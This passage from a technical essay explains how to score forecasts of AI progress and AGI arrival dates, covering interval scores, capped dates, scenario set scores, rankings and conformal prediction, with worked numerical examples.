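- **Belief A.** There is an 80% chance, spread evenly, that a capability arrives during 2027, and a 20% chance spread evenly over 2029–2031.
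- **Belief B.** There is an 80% chance spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, and the same 20% over 2029–2031.

The shortest 80% interval is 2027 under A and 2027–2028 under B. Someone who assigns 99% probability to A and 1% to B gives slightly less than 80% to 2027, so their shortest 80% interval is already 2027–2028. Any weight on B, however small, has this effect.

An expected score can't jump like that. Suppose the one-year interval scores 1 point higher than the two-year interval under A and 5 points lower under B. For the person who gives B a 1% chance, the one-year interval's expected score is still higher by 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.94 points, although it is now the wrong answer. A different scoring rule would change the 1 and the 5, but a small enough probability of B would always produce the same failure.

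This proof relies on distributions with flat stretches or gaps. Brehmer and Gneiting left open whether a score exists if every forecaster's beliefs are smooth and give some probability to every value, as with mixtures of bell curves. Survey designers can't assume their respondents have such beliefs, though.

The Winkler score can rank a longer, less well calibrated interval above the shortest interval with the right coverage. Askanazi and colleagues give an example with a skewed distribution between 0 and 1, where low values are the most likely. The shortest 75% interval is 0.13 wide. A rival interval is 0.19 wide and has only 70% coverage, but its endpoints are closer to those of the equal-tailed interval, so it gets a better (lower) expected Winkler score, 0.26 against 0.29. The forecaster who gave the shortest interval made no forecasting error, but may have misjudged which kind of interval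 the scorer wanted.

Askanazi and colleagues took results like this as a reason to replace intervals with full distributions. That seems too strong when the organizer of a survey can ask for the 10% and 90% points. Their argument does apply to collections of published AI forecasts, many of which give a range but not the probability on each side of it. SPIES, which builds a range from the most probable bins, also tends towards the shortest interval, so anyone scoring its results should compute the equal-tailed interval from the same bins.

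Another advantage of the equal-tailed interval is that it stays equal-tailed when the scale changes. If 4 and 16 hours are the 10% and 90% points, then 2 and 4 are the corresponding points on a scale of doublings above one hour. The shortest interval in hours may not be the shortest when converted to doublings.

### Fixing the width instead

The organizer can also fix the interval's length and ask forecasters where to put it, for example by asking which five-year period is most likely to contain the arrival of AGI. Brehmer and Gneiting call the answer a *modal interval*. It is elicitable with a score that gives 1 point if the interval contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the probability that the interval contains the outcome, so forecasters maximize it by reporting the interval they consider most probable.

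This is also essentially the only score that works. The proof compares two periods that don't overlap. If the outcome falls outside both, they must get the same score. Otherwise, shifting probability among outside outcomes could change which period had the better expected score without changing which was more probable. A similar argument shows that a hit must add the same amount to the score whichever period is forecast and wherever in it the outcome falls.

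The answer identifies the forecaster's best five-year period but not its probability, which could be 15% or 90%. The scorer could also ask for that probability, p, and subtract (p − o)² from the score, where o is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If the forecaster believes the period's probability is q, the expected total is q² − (p − q)². The forecaster still does best by choosing the most probable period and reporting its probability honestly.

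### One correct interval or all of them

When a question has many correct answers, the organizer can ask for one of them or for the complete set. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues call the first report *selective* and the second *exhaustive* in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2020). They prove that, under mild conditions, a score can exist for at most one of the two.

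The median is a simple case. Someone who gives 2030 and 2040 a 50% chance each can correctly name any year from 2030 to 2040 as the median, and all of these answers have the same expected absolute error. The theorem then implies that no score can make the person report the whole range of medians.

No score elicits a single range with at least 80% coverage, but a score can elicit the full list of such ranges. For every range on the list, the scorer subtracts 0.8 points and adds 1 point if the range contains the outcome. A range with a 90% chance gains 0.1 points on average and one with a 70% chance loses 0.1, so the forecaster should list all the ranges that reach 80% and no others. This is impractical as a survey question because the respondent would have to give, for every possible starting year, the earliest end year that brings the probability up to 80%. Someone who can do that could probably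 give a full distribution more easily.

The shortest interval fails on both counts. Fissler and colleagues examine a common conversational format, a best guess plus or minus a margin. If the best guess is the forecaster's own mean or median, and the margin must give 80% coverage, no score with a smooth expected value elicits the pair. They conjecture that no score does. The margin can be elicited if the organizer fixes the midpoint and asks only for the margin.

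### Several intervals at once

One interval gives two points of a distribution. A forecaster who adds a median and a second interval gives five, and a single number can score them all. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the *weighted interval score*, which the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted for predictions of deaths and hospital admissions. For a median m and K intervals, it is:

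WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × W₁ + … + (α_K/2) × W_K] / (K + ½)

Each W is the Winkler score of one interval. The Hub asked for 11 intervals, with coverage from 10% to 98%. With many evenly spaced levels, the combined score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, and with no intervals it is the absolute error of the median. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, describes the combined score as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

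Suppose each forecaster in the benchmark example also gives a median and a 50% interval. Then α/2 is 0.25, and each point by which the result falls outside the interval adds a penalty of 4. The result is still 81.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 87 | 88 |
| 50% interval | 84 to 90 | 87 to 89 |
| 80% interval | 80 to 92 | 85 to 91 |
| ½ × error of the median | 3.0 | 3.5 |
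| 0.25 × Winkler score of the 50% interval | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 × Winkler score of the 80% interval | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Total divided by 2.5 | **3.48** | **5.84** |

The score also splits into a part for width and a part for misses. Width accounts for 1.08 of the first forecaster's 3.48 and 0.44 of the second's 5.84. The rest is the penalty for forecasting too high. Keeping separate totals for forecasts that were too high and too low would show whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place, which coverage alone can't show.

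The weighted interval score and the logarithmic score can rank two forecasts differently when the outcome is far from both. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31 with one that has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, for an outcome of 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better logarithmic score because its wider spread makes 190 a little more probable. The second gets a better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190.

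If the number being forecast is hospital beds, Bracher and colleagues argue, the second forecast was more useful because it would have led to better preparation. The same could be true of AI, where several results have been far above what forecasters expected. But the logarithmic score is better for a scorer who mainly wants to discourage forecasters from giving very low probabilities to events that then happen.

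Bracher and colleagues warn that scores for distant dates vary more and can dominate an average over many questions, so they recommend also looking at each time horizon separately. Adding raw scores makes no sense in a survey that mixes dollars with percentages. Epidemic forecasters have a relative score, for which they divide one model's average score by each rival's and take the geometric mean of the ratios.

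### Dates that may never come

All of these scores assume that the outcome is a number, but "When will AGI arrive?" has no numerical answer if AGI never arrives. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 if it does. (The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a middle date of 2047.) If we again treat the experts' medians as one person's beliefs, we can multiply the conditional probabilities by 0.8 to get the overall probabilities.

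| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The range 2039–2065 has an overall probability of only 60% − 20% = 40%, although it looks like an ordinary 50% interval. An honest equal-tailed 80% interval would run from the 10% point, before 2039, to the 90% point. But only 80% of the probability falls before 2100, and the survey didn't measure how the other 20% divides between "after 2100" and "never". If this person gives "never" more than 10%, the 80% interval has no finite upper end, because the cumulative probability stays below 90%. The widest equal-tailed interval that the published figures determine is the 60% interval, from 2039 to 2100.

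The Winkler score also fails here. If AGI never arrives, every finite upper endpoint misses by an infinite distance. A forecaster who gives this outcome any probability therefore has an infinite expected score whether they say 2065 or 2500, so the score gives them no reason to prefer either. Their beliefs about the arrival date also have no finite mean, which Brehmer and Gneiting's result for the Winkler score requires.

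One solution is to score two answers separately, using the Brier score for the probability that AGI arrives before 2100 and the Winkler score for the conditional interval if it does. This is proper if the scorer waits until 2100. A scorer who grades only the arrivals so far in 2045 will favor people who gave early dates, because the late arrivals haven't happened yet.

The other way is to change the quantity being forecast. The scorer picks a horizon in advance, say 2100, and records the year of arrival or 2100, whichever is earlier. This *capped date* is always finite. Schlag and van der Weele use a similar rule for their own interval score, treating any outcome beyond a stated range as if it were at the boundary. They intend the range to be wide enough that the expert expects the outcome to fall inside it, whereas here the forecaster gives the date a 20% chance of reaching the cap.

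With the cap at 2100, the honest 60% interval is still 2039 to 2100, where the upper end now means "2100 or later, or never". Each year of a miss adds a penalty of 2/0.4 = 5 points. Reporting 2039 to 2065 instead would cut 35 points of width, but it has a 20% chance of missing by 35 years and another 20% chance of missing by about 17.5 years on average, assuming arrivals between 2065 and 2100 are evenly spread. The expected penalty is 5 × (0.2 × 35 + 0.2 × 17.5) = 52.5 points, so the shorter interval's expected score is 17.5 points worse.

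An earlier cap lets a forecast be scored sooner but tests less of it. If the cap is 2050, the honest interval becomes 2039 to 2050. It scores 11 if AGI hasn't arrived by 2050 and 11 + 5 × 4 = 31 if it arrives in 2035. Someone who is sure of 2055 and someone who is sure of "never" both report 2050 for both endpoints, so they get the same score.

Organizers of an American influenza forecasting challenge capped the penalty under a logarithmic score, and Bracher and colleagues note that the score was then no longer proper. Capping the outcome, here the date, does not cause this problem, because forecasters know beforehand that they are forecasting the capped date.

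Surveys can also avoid intervals by asking for the probability of arrival by given years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a large survey of AI researchers in which respondents gave three year-probability pairs for each milestone. This format allows for a milestone that never arrives, because the probabilities don't have to reach 100%. Each pair is a yes-or-no forecast that the Brier score can grade once its year has passed. Adding up such scores for every year until the horizon gives, in effect, the continuous ranked probability score of the capped date.

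## Scoring sets and ranked lists of scenarios

A score for a set of scenarios needs to penalize the set's size, because a forecaster who lists every scenario is certain to include the right one. Unlike an interval, a set has no width to penalize, so the simplest method is to add a penalty for each scenario listed.

### A price for each scenario

Set score = number of scenarios listed + (1/λ if the true scenario is missing)

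The organizer picks λ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance, and lower scores are better. At λ = 0.2, leaving out the true scenario adds 5 points, as much as listing five scenarios. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) uses the score in this form. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) traces an equivalent version to work by Ha in 1996 on computer programs that may give several answers when they can't narrow them down to one.

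A forecaster who adds a scenario with probability p to the list always loses 1 point, but avoids losing 1/λ points if that scenario occurs. The expected benefit is p/λ points, which is at least as large as the 1-point loss when p is at least λ, whatever else is on the list. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by listing every scenario with a probability of at least λ and no others. This list is called the *threshold set*.

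The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave moderate progress 47% on average, slow progress 39% and rapid progress 14%. If one person held these beliefs, their expected scores would be:

| List | λ = 0.5 (a miss costs 2) | λ = 0.2 (a miss costs 5) | λ = 0.1 (a miss costs 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **2.00** | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Moderate | 2.06 | 3.65 | 6.30 |
| Moderate, slow | 2.28 | **2.70** | 3.40 |
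| Moderate, slow, rapid | 3.00 | 3.00 | **3.00** |

At λ = 0.2, rapid progress is below the threshold, and adding it would make the expected score 0.30 worse. At λ = 0.1, it meets the threshold, so all three scenarios belong in the set. A planner can set λ to the cost of preparing for a scenario divided by the loss from being unprepared for it.

As λ approaches zero, the honest list grows to include everything the forecaster considers possible. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) studies how to pay online workers for ticking every option they think could be correct. On a hard labeling question, their ticks show partial knowledge that a single choice would hide. But most forecasters give slow, moderate and rapid AI progress at least some chance, so they would tick all three.

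### When the honest list is empty

At λ = 0.5, the best report in the table is an empty list, because no scenario has a 50% chance and adding any of them would worsen the expected score. An empty list is also best at λ = 0.2 for someone who thinks that six scenarios are equally likely, since each has only a 17% chance. Similarly, a fixed penalty on width can lead an uncertain forecaster to give a narrower interval. A very uncertain forecaster can thus give a shorter list than a fairly confident one, so a reader who sees only the length of the list could mistake doubt for confidence.

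The organizer could require at least one scenario, but the forecaster would then name the most likely one, which hides the doubt even better. A second remedy is to make the penalty for each further scenario smaller than the last. *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs* (2025) considers penalties that rise ever more slowly as the set grows. If the first scenario adds 1 point, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the penalty is 1.97 points for listing all six and 5 for listing none, so the uncertain forecaster lists them all. But the list no longer has a single cut-off. The second scenario now needs a probability of 10% to be worth listing and the third only 5%, so readers have to know the penalty for each position to interpret the list.

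Asking for the probability that the list contains the truth, and adding a Brier penalty for that answer, can distort the list. Suppose λ = 0.15, so that rapid progress, at 14%, should be left off. The two-scenario list has an expected set score of 2.93 and the full list has 3.00. But even if the forecaster honestly reports 86%, the two-scenario list also has an expected Brier penalty of 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.12, which brings its total to 3.05. The full list is certain to contain the truth and has no such penalty, so the forecaster does better by listing everything.

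Some payment rules for surveys let people skip a question instead. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) analyzes one that Shah and Zhou devised for a series of questions. Each correct answer multiplies the payment by 1/T, and a single wrong answer reduces the whole payment to zero. Giving an answer that has probability p of being correct multiplies the expected payment by p/T, so people should answer when they are at least T confident and skip otherwise. With T = 0.5, our forecaster would skip the question about AI progress. The rule suits unrelated questions better than AI forecasts, which tend to come true or fail together. Someone who has answered "rapid" to one question can ignore every future in which that answer is wrong, because the payment there is zero. They should therefore answer the next question as if progress were certain to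 be rapid.

### Several thresholds at once

A single list shows only which side of λ each probability is on. An organizer can learn more by asking for several lists and adding up their scores. Our forecaster would give these:

- **At least 40%:** moderate.
- **At least 20%:** moderate and slow.
- **At least 5%:** moderate, slow and rapid.

A reader now knows that moderate progress has at least a 40% chance, slow progress between 20% and 40%, and rapid progress between 5% and 20%. Each list is scored separately, and answering honestly is best for each list's score, so it is also best for the total.

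If we keep adding thresholds, we arrive at the logarithmic score. Imagine that a forecaster gives a list for every λ between 0 and 1, and that the organizer averages the scores. A scenario with a reported probability of 47% appears on 47% of the lists, so it adds 0.47 to their average length. The probabilities add up to 1, and so the average length is always 1. The scenario that occurs, with reported probability q, is missing from every list with λ above q. The average penalty for those misses is the integral of 1/λ from q to 1, which equals −ln q. The total is therefore:

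Average set score = 1 − ln q

This is the logarithmic penalty plus 1. A set score with one threshold tests only part of what the logarithmic score tests. Zhang and Bates prove the matching result for evidence. They show that the improvement a new piece of information makes to the best expected set score, averaged over all thresholds, equals Shannon information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

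The average can hide large differences between slices. In an artificial example, Zhang and Bates compare two pieces of information whose Shannon information is almost the same. One shortens prediction sets more when the required coverage is above 60%, and the other shortens them more when it is lower. Similarly, one forecaster could win a contest at λ = 0.05 and another could win it at λ = 0.4, so the organizer should choose λ based on how the forecasts will be used, before seeing any of them.

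### Why no score elicits the smallest covering set

No score can elicit the smallest set of scenarios that a forecaster is at least 70% sure contains the truth, although most people would find it more natural to ask for coverage directly like this. Comparing two people's beliefs about three scenarios with an even mixture of those beliefs shows why.

| Beliefs (first, second, third) | Coverage of first and second | Coverage of first and third | Correct answers |
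|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60%, 20%, 20% | 80% | 80% | Both pairs |
| B: 50%, 35%, 15% | 85% | 65% | First and second only |
| Even mixture: 55%, 27.5%, 17.5% | 82.5% | 72.5% | Both pairs |

No single scenario reaches 70% in any row, and neither do the second and third together. The argument is then the same as for ranges with 80% coverage. The two pairs must tie under A, and the first pair must score better under B, so the first pair also scores better under the mixture. But both pairs are correct under the mixture, so they should tie.

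Fissler and colleagues prove the general rule behind this example. If a score exists and two beliefs share some correct answers, those shared answers must be exactly the correct ones for every mixture of the two beliefs. Here A and B share only one correct pair, but their mixture has two, so no such score exists. Brehmer and Gneiting report a closely related earlier result by Lambert and Shoham (2009), that no score elicits a range with guaranteed coverage when the outcomes are a finite ordered list, such as slow, moderate and rapid.

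Asking for the more probable of the smallest sets would remove the tie under the mixture, where the question has two correct answers, but a different problem appears among people who give the first scenario close to 70%. Someone just above 70% should list it alone, and someone just below should add whichever of the other two is likelier. Expected scores change gradually with beliefs, so at exactly 70% the single scenario must tie with the longer list.

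That requirement implies further ties. An expected score is a weighted average, so if two reports tie for several ways of dividing the remaining 30%, they tie for all of them. "First and second" therefore ties with "first and third" for anyone who gives the first scenario 70%, even if they give the second 30% and the third nothing. The two pairs must also tie for anyone who considers the second and third equally likely, such as someone who believes 50%, 25%, 25%. A score can satisfy all these conditions only by treating the two pairs identically in every outcome, which leaves forecasters no reason to choose the likelier pair.

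Lambert and Shoham worked out when a multiple-choice question about an uncertain event has a payment that makes honest answers best. With three scenarios, each possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one scenario, and each answer covers the region of beliefs for which it is correct. Frongillo and Kash generalize Lambert and Shoham's condition: the regions must form a *power diagram*, where each region has a center and a weight, and a point belongs to the region for which its squared distance to the center, minus the weight, is smallest.

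For the question "which scenario is most likely?", the centers are the corners of the triangle and the weights are equal, as *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) illustrates with sun, rain and snow. The regions for the threshold set also form a power diagram, because their borders are straight lines that run all the way across the triangle. The regions for the smallest covering set overlap over a whole area, which a power diagram doesn't allow. The tie-break removes the overlap, but the border between the two pairs then stops partway along the side of the region for the first scenario alone, forming a T-junction, which is also impossible in a power diagram. Someone designing a new survey format can test it the same way with a linear program.

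The simplest way to get a smallest covering set is to ask for probabilities, score them, and let the reader add scenarios, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches 70%. Chzhen and colleagues point out that the resulting set has the intended coverage only if the probabilities are calibrated, and that it can be too large to be useful.

An organizer with many questions can require 70% coverage only on average, rather than on every question. Suppose our forecaster also answers a second question, where the three possible outcomes have probabilities of 93%, 5% and 2%. They need to list two scenarios for the first question and one for the second to reach 70% on each, but one scenario for each is enough to reach 70% on average, because 47% and 93% average 70%. Chzhen and colleagues show that applying one probability threshold to every question gives the shortest lists with a given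 average coverage. Here any threshold above 39% and up to 47% works. Conformal prediction is a way to choose such a threshold from past errors. Coverage becomes uneven, though, since the list for AI progress now has only a 47% chance of containing the truth.

### Fixed-length lists and rankings

An organizer can also fix the length of the list and ask for the k most likely scenarios. The hit-or-miss score for fixed-length intervals works here too. The forecaster gets 1 point if the true scenario is on the list and 0 otherwise, so higher is better. With k = 2, our forecaster does best by naming moderate and slow, which gives an expected score of 0.86.

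The best-known use is the ImageNet image-recognition contest, where programs give five guesses for the main object in a photograph. Chzhen and colleagues object that five is too many for a clear picture and may be too few for an ambiguous one. Scenario lists have the same weakness. A forecaster who is 98% sure of moderate progress still has to name a second scenario, and readers may take it seriously. To reduce this problem, the organizer can use the set score but allow at most k scenarios. The best report is then the threshold set, cut down to its k most likely members if it has more than k.

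A ranked list can reward the order as well. Give 3 points if the true scenario is in first place, 2 if it is second and 1 if it is third. Our forecaster's honest ranking is moderate, slow, rapid:

3 × 0.47 + 2 × 0.39 + 1 × 0.14 = 2.33

Putting slow first and moderate second would lower this to 2.25. The difference of 0.08 is the gap in points between the two places (3 − 2) times the gap between the two probabilities (0.47 − 0.39). In general, if a less likely scenario is ranked above a more likely one, swapping them raises the expected score by the product of those gaps. A forecaster can keep swapping until the order matches the probabilities, so the honest order has the highest expected score. This result is called the *rearrangement inequality*, and it holds for any points that fall from each place to the next. The list of the k most likely scenarios is the special case in which the first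 k places earn 1 point and the rest earn nothing, which is why that score gives no incentive to order the scenarios within the list.

A ranking doesn't show how much more likely one scenario is than another. Someone who believes 34%, 33%, 33% and someone who believes 98%, 1%, 1% can both honestly submit the same ranking. The first person has little reason to get the order right, because reversing their list would lower their expected score only from 2.01 to 1.99. Reversing the second person's list would lower theirs from 2.97 to 1.03. An organizer who wants to keep the ease of a ranking can ask forecasters to draw a line below the last scenario with at least a 20% chance. The organizer can then apply the ranking score to the order and the set score to the scenarios above the line.

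### How splitting and merging change the answer

All of these reports depend on how the list's author divides up the future. Suppose the author splits moderate progress into three versions, according to whether research, office work or robotics advances most. Our forecaster gives them 16%, 16% and 15%, which still adds up to 47%. At λ = 0.2, none of the three reaches the threshold but slow progress does, so the honest list changes from "moderate and slow" to "slow". The list now leaves out moderate progress, which the forecaster still thinks is the most likely outcome.

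Fixed-length lists and rankings have the same problem. After moderate progress is split, the two most likely scenarios are slow progress and one version of moderate progress, with a combined probability of 55% instead of 86%. In a ranking, slow progress moves from second place to first. Merging has the opposite effect. If the author combines slow and rapid progress into "anything but moderate", that scenario gets 53% and ranks above moderate progress. An author can therefore make a scenario look more likely by leaving it whole and splitting the others.

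Full probabilities largely avoid this, because readers can add the three versions back together. They don't remove the psychological effect of unpacking, though. Splitting moderate progress into versions tends to raise its total probability, even though it makes it less likely that any of them will appear on a threshold list.

For sets, the repair is to charge by size instead of by number. *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs* allows a general measure of a set's size in place of the count. If each scenario has a size that the organizer fixes in advance, the score becomes:

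Weighted set score = total size of the scenarios listed + (1/λ if the true scenario is missing)

A scenario now belongs on the honest list when its probability is at least λ times its size. If slow and rapid progress each have size 1 and the three versions of moderate progress have size ⅓ each, each version needs a probability of only 6.7% at λ = 0.2. All three qualify, so the honest list again covers moderate and slow progress. A split can still change the list if the probability is very uneven across the parts, but the change then reflects the forecaster's beliefs. If one version had 40% and the other two 3.5% each, the list would rightly include only the first of the three.

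It is hard to decide how large a scenario is. A range of dates can be measured in years, but a story has no obvious size, and counting its details would reward authors for padding. One solution is to give every broad scenario the same size and divide that size among its parts, which requires agreement on what the broad scenarios are. Another is to use each scenario's probability in an earlier survey as its size. Splitting a scenario then leaves the total size unchanged, as long as the parts' survey probabilities add up to that of the whole.

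However, baseline sizes change what the list means. If the economists' averages are the baseline and λ is 1, a scenario belongs on the list when the forecaster finds it at least as likely as the economists did. Someone who gives slow progress 30%, moderate 45% and rapid 25% would list only rapid progress, the scenario they find least likely. The list shows where this person disagrees with the economists, and it would mislead a reader who took it as a list of likely futures.

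### Credit for near misses

Like the Brier and logarithmic scores, the scores for sets and rankings give no credit for a near miss. When scenarios have a natural order, the *ranked probability score* can give that credit. It applies the continuous ranked probability score to a few ordered cases. For our three scenarios there are two yes-or-no questions to score, whether progress will be slow and whether it will be slow or moderate:

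Ranked probability penalty = (p_slow − o₁)² + (p_slow + p_moderate − o₂)²

Here o₁ is 1 if progress is slow, and o₂ is 1 if it is slow or moderate. Otherwise they are 0. Honest probabilities get the best expected score on each question, so they also do so on the total. Compare two forecasters who both gave rapid progress a 10% chance, in the event that it occurs:

| Forecast (slow, moderate, rapid) | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Ranked probability penalty |
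|---|---|---|---|
| Favored moderate: 20, 70, 10 | 1.34 | 2.30 | **0.85** |
| Favored slow: 70, 20, 10 | 1.34 | 2.30 | **1.30** |

Both forecasts get the same result on the first two scores. The first forecaster does better on the ranked probability score, because the second was also badly wrong about whether progress would be slow. Whether the first should score better depends on how people use the forecast. A government that prepared for moderate progress might be partly ready for rapid progress, for example because it had already expanded retraining. But if all that matters is whether AI surpasses the best human minds, the two should score equally, as they do on the logarithmic score, because both gave that outcome 10%.

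This score also depends on how the scenarios are divided. A forecaster who is certain of slow progress gets a penalty of 2 if rapid progress occurs. Splitting moderate progress into a lower and an upper half adds a yes-or-no question and raises the penalty to 3. The organizer can correct for this by weighting the questions and keeping the total weight the same. Weights can also account for unequal steps. If the step from moderate to rapid seems twice as large as the one from slow to moderate, the second question's squared error can count double. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

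The ranked probability score would suit the OECD's four scenarios, which are already arranged by pace, but other sets can be harder to order. A "none of these" case, such as rapid progress in software combined with slow progress in robotics, has no place in the order. The organizer can score its probability separately with the Brier score, then apply the ranked probability score to the remaining scenarios only if one of them occurs. For the ranked score, forecasters give probabilities assuming that one of the listed scenarios will occur.

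When scenarios form groups but have no single order, a set score can still penalize near misses less than other wrong answers. *Classification Under Partial Reject Options* (2022) uses one penalty for extra answers from the same group as the truth and another for extra answers from other groups, and applies the method to data on birds. The UK Government's five scenarios could be divided by capability into three groups, with Slow Burn and Open Frontier in one where progress slows, Take-Off alone in another, and the remaining two scenarios in the third.

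Suppose a panel will choose the best-matching scenario, and a forecaster gives Slow Burn 35% and both Open Frontier and Take-Off 15%. At λ = 0.2, listing the true scenario improves the score by a net 4 points, and listing a wrong one worsens it by 1. Under the ordinary set score, neither of the 15% scenarios is worth listing. Now suppose the rule doesn't penalize extra scenarios from the same group as the true one. Listing Open Frontier then loses a point only if the truth lies outside its group, which has a 50% chance, so listing it gains 4 × 0.15 − 0.50 = 0.10 points on average. Take-Off is the only scenario in its group, so listing it still loses an average of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 points. The rule produces coherent lists, but it also means that a scenario can be listed mainly because it resembles a likely one.

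### Choosing a form of report

| Form of report | Score | What it elicits | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario | 1 point if it occurs | The most likely scenario | How likely it is, and how the others compare |
| A list of k scenarios | 1 point if one of them occurs | The k likeliest scenarios | Their order and total probability |
| A list of any length | Number listed, plus 1/λ for a miss | Every scenario with a probability of at least λ | The list's coverage, and how far each probability is from λ |
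| A list weighted by size | Total size, plus 1/λ for a miss | Every scenario with a probability of at least λ times its size | The same, and which scenarios are likeliest if readers don't know the sizes |
| The smallest list with at least 70% coverage | None exists | Nothing reliably | Whether the forecaster followed the instructions |
| A ranking | Points that fall with each place | The order of the probabilities | The gaps between them |
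| A probability for each scenario | Brier or logarithmic score | All the probabilities | No probabilities, but the score ignores near misses |
| A probability for each ordered scenario | Ranked probability score | All the probabilities | No probabilities, but the score depends on the spacing of the scenarios |

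## Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

Scores reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but those beliefs can be wrong, and people's ranges are usually too narrow. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of the next interval from the sizes of past errors, regardless of how confident the forecaster feels. Under one assumption, that interval has a guaranteed chance of containing the outcome, however poor the forecasts are. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the early 2000s, mainly for use with machine-learning models.

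### From past errors to an interval

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest version, *split conformal prediction*. For forecasts of benchmark scores, it works like this:

1. Choose a forecasting method and stop adjusting it.
2. Use it on n cases that played no part in choosing it, and record how far each forecast missed.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The half-brackets mean "round up", and α is the share of misses you will accept, so α = 0.1 for 90% coverage.
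4. For the next forecast, include every outcome that would give an error no larger than that one.

Suppose 19 forecasts had these absolute errors, in percentage points: 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 4.5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 20 and 31. For 90% coverage, we use the 18th smallest error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. That error is 20 points, so if the next forecast is a score of 60%, the interval runs from 40% to 80%. For 80% coverage, we would use the 16th smallest error, 14 points, and the interval would run from 46% to 74%.

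The "split" is between the cases used to develop the forecasting method and the cases used to measure its errors. An analyst who fits a trend line to 19 past scores can't reuse those scores in step 2, because the line's errors on them will be smaller than its errors on new scores.

The "error" can be any measure of how badly an outcome fits the forecast, such as the number of doublings by which the forecast missed. Another version of the method works with forecasts that are already ranges. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes this version for the output of statistical models. The error is then the distance from the outcome to the nearer endpoint, positive if the outcome fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside.

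We can use this method to correct an expert's overconfident ranges without asking the expert to feel less confident. Suppose an expert has given 19 ranges, and the 18th smallest error is 6 points. We then extend the expert's next range by 6 points at each end, so 70–80% becomes 64–86%. If the expert's ranges had been too wide, the 18th smallest error would be negative, and we would narrow the next range instead.

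### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the past and future cases would not change their joint probability. If this holds and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when ranked together with the 19 old ones.

The interval misses the outcome only if the new error is larger than the 18th smallest old one. In that case at least 18 old errors are smaller, so the new error ranks 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2 in 20, and the interval therefore has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. In general:

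Chance that the set contains the outcome = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

Rounding up makes the coverage probability at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties between errors can only raise it.

The formula uses n + 1 because we have to count the new case as well as the n past ones. With 20 past errors, taking 90% of 20 would give the 18th smallest error and coverage of 18/21, or 86%. The formula gives the 19th, with coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

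The proof uses no facts about the forecaster or the shape of the distribution, so a bad forecaster gets the same coverage as a good one, but with wider intervals.

### The fewest cases that can work

With eight past errors and a target of 90%, the formula selects the ninth smallest error, because 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 rounds up to 9. There are only eight errors, so the only set with the guarantee is one that includes every possible outcome. For a smaller set, the position must be no greater than n, the number of past errors, which requires n to be at least 1/α − 1.

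| Coverage wanted | Fewest past cases |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

With the minimum number of past errors, the largest one sets the interval's width, so a single outlier can determine it. In our example, a 95% interval would extend 31 points on each side of the forecast instead of 20.

### Choosing scenarios from a record

For a list of scenarios, the error can be one minus the probability that the forecaster gave to the scenario that occurred. Suppose a forecaster has answered 19 earlier questions, each with a few possible outcomes, and the two lowest probabilities they gave to what then happened were 4% and 11%. The 18th smallest of the 19 errors is the second largest, which comes from the 11% case. The 90% set for a new question then contains every scenario to which the forecaster gives a probability of at least 11%.

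Someone who gives slow AI progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14% would have to list all three. For 80% coverage, the 16th smallest error comes from the 22% case, and the list shrinks to slow and moderate progress. Zhang and Bates note that this procedure produces a threshold set. The past record now determines λ, which the organizer chose before.

The coverage guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities. If a forecaster often gives 2% to outcomes that then happen, the cut-off falls and the lists get longer. But the guarantee does require the earlier questions to be exchangeable with the new one, and nobody has 19 resolved questions about slow, moderate and rapid progress.

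Zhang and Bates also describe a different error, from a method called *adaptive prediction sets*. This error is the sum of the scenarios' probabilities, from the most likely scenario down to the one that occurred. The full version counts only a random fraction of the last probability. Without that randomness, the error here is 0.47 for moderate progress, 0.86 for slow and 1 for rapid. If the 18th smallest past error is 0.97, the 90% set contains moderate and slow progress. The set based on the earlier error also includes rapid progress, so the choice of error can change which scenarios a planner hears about, even though the guaranteed coverage is the same.

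### An average over many cases

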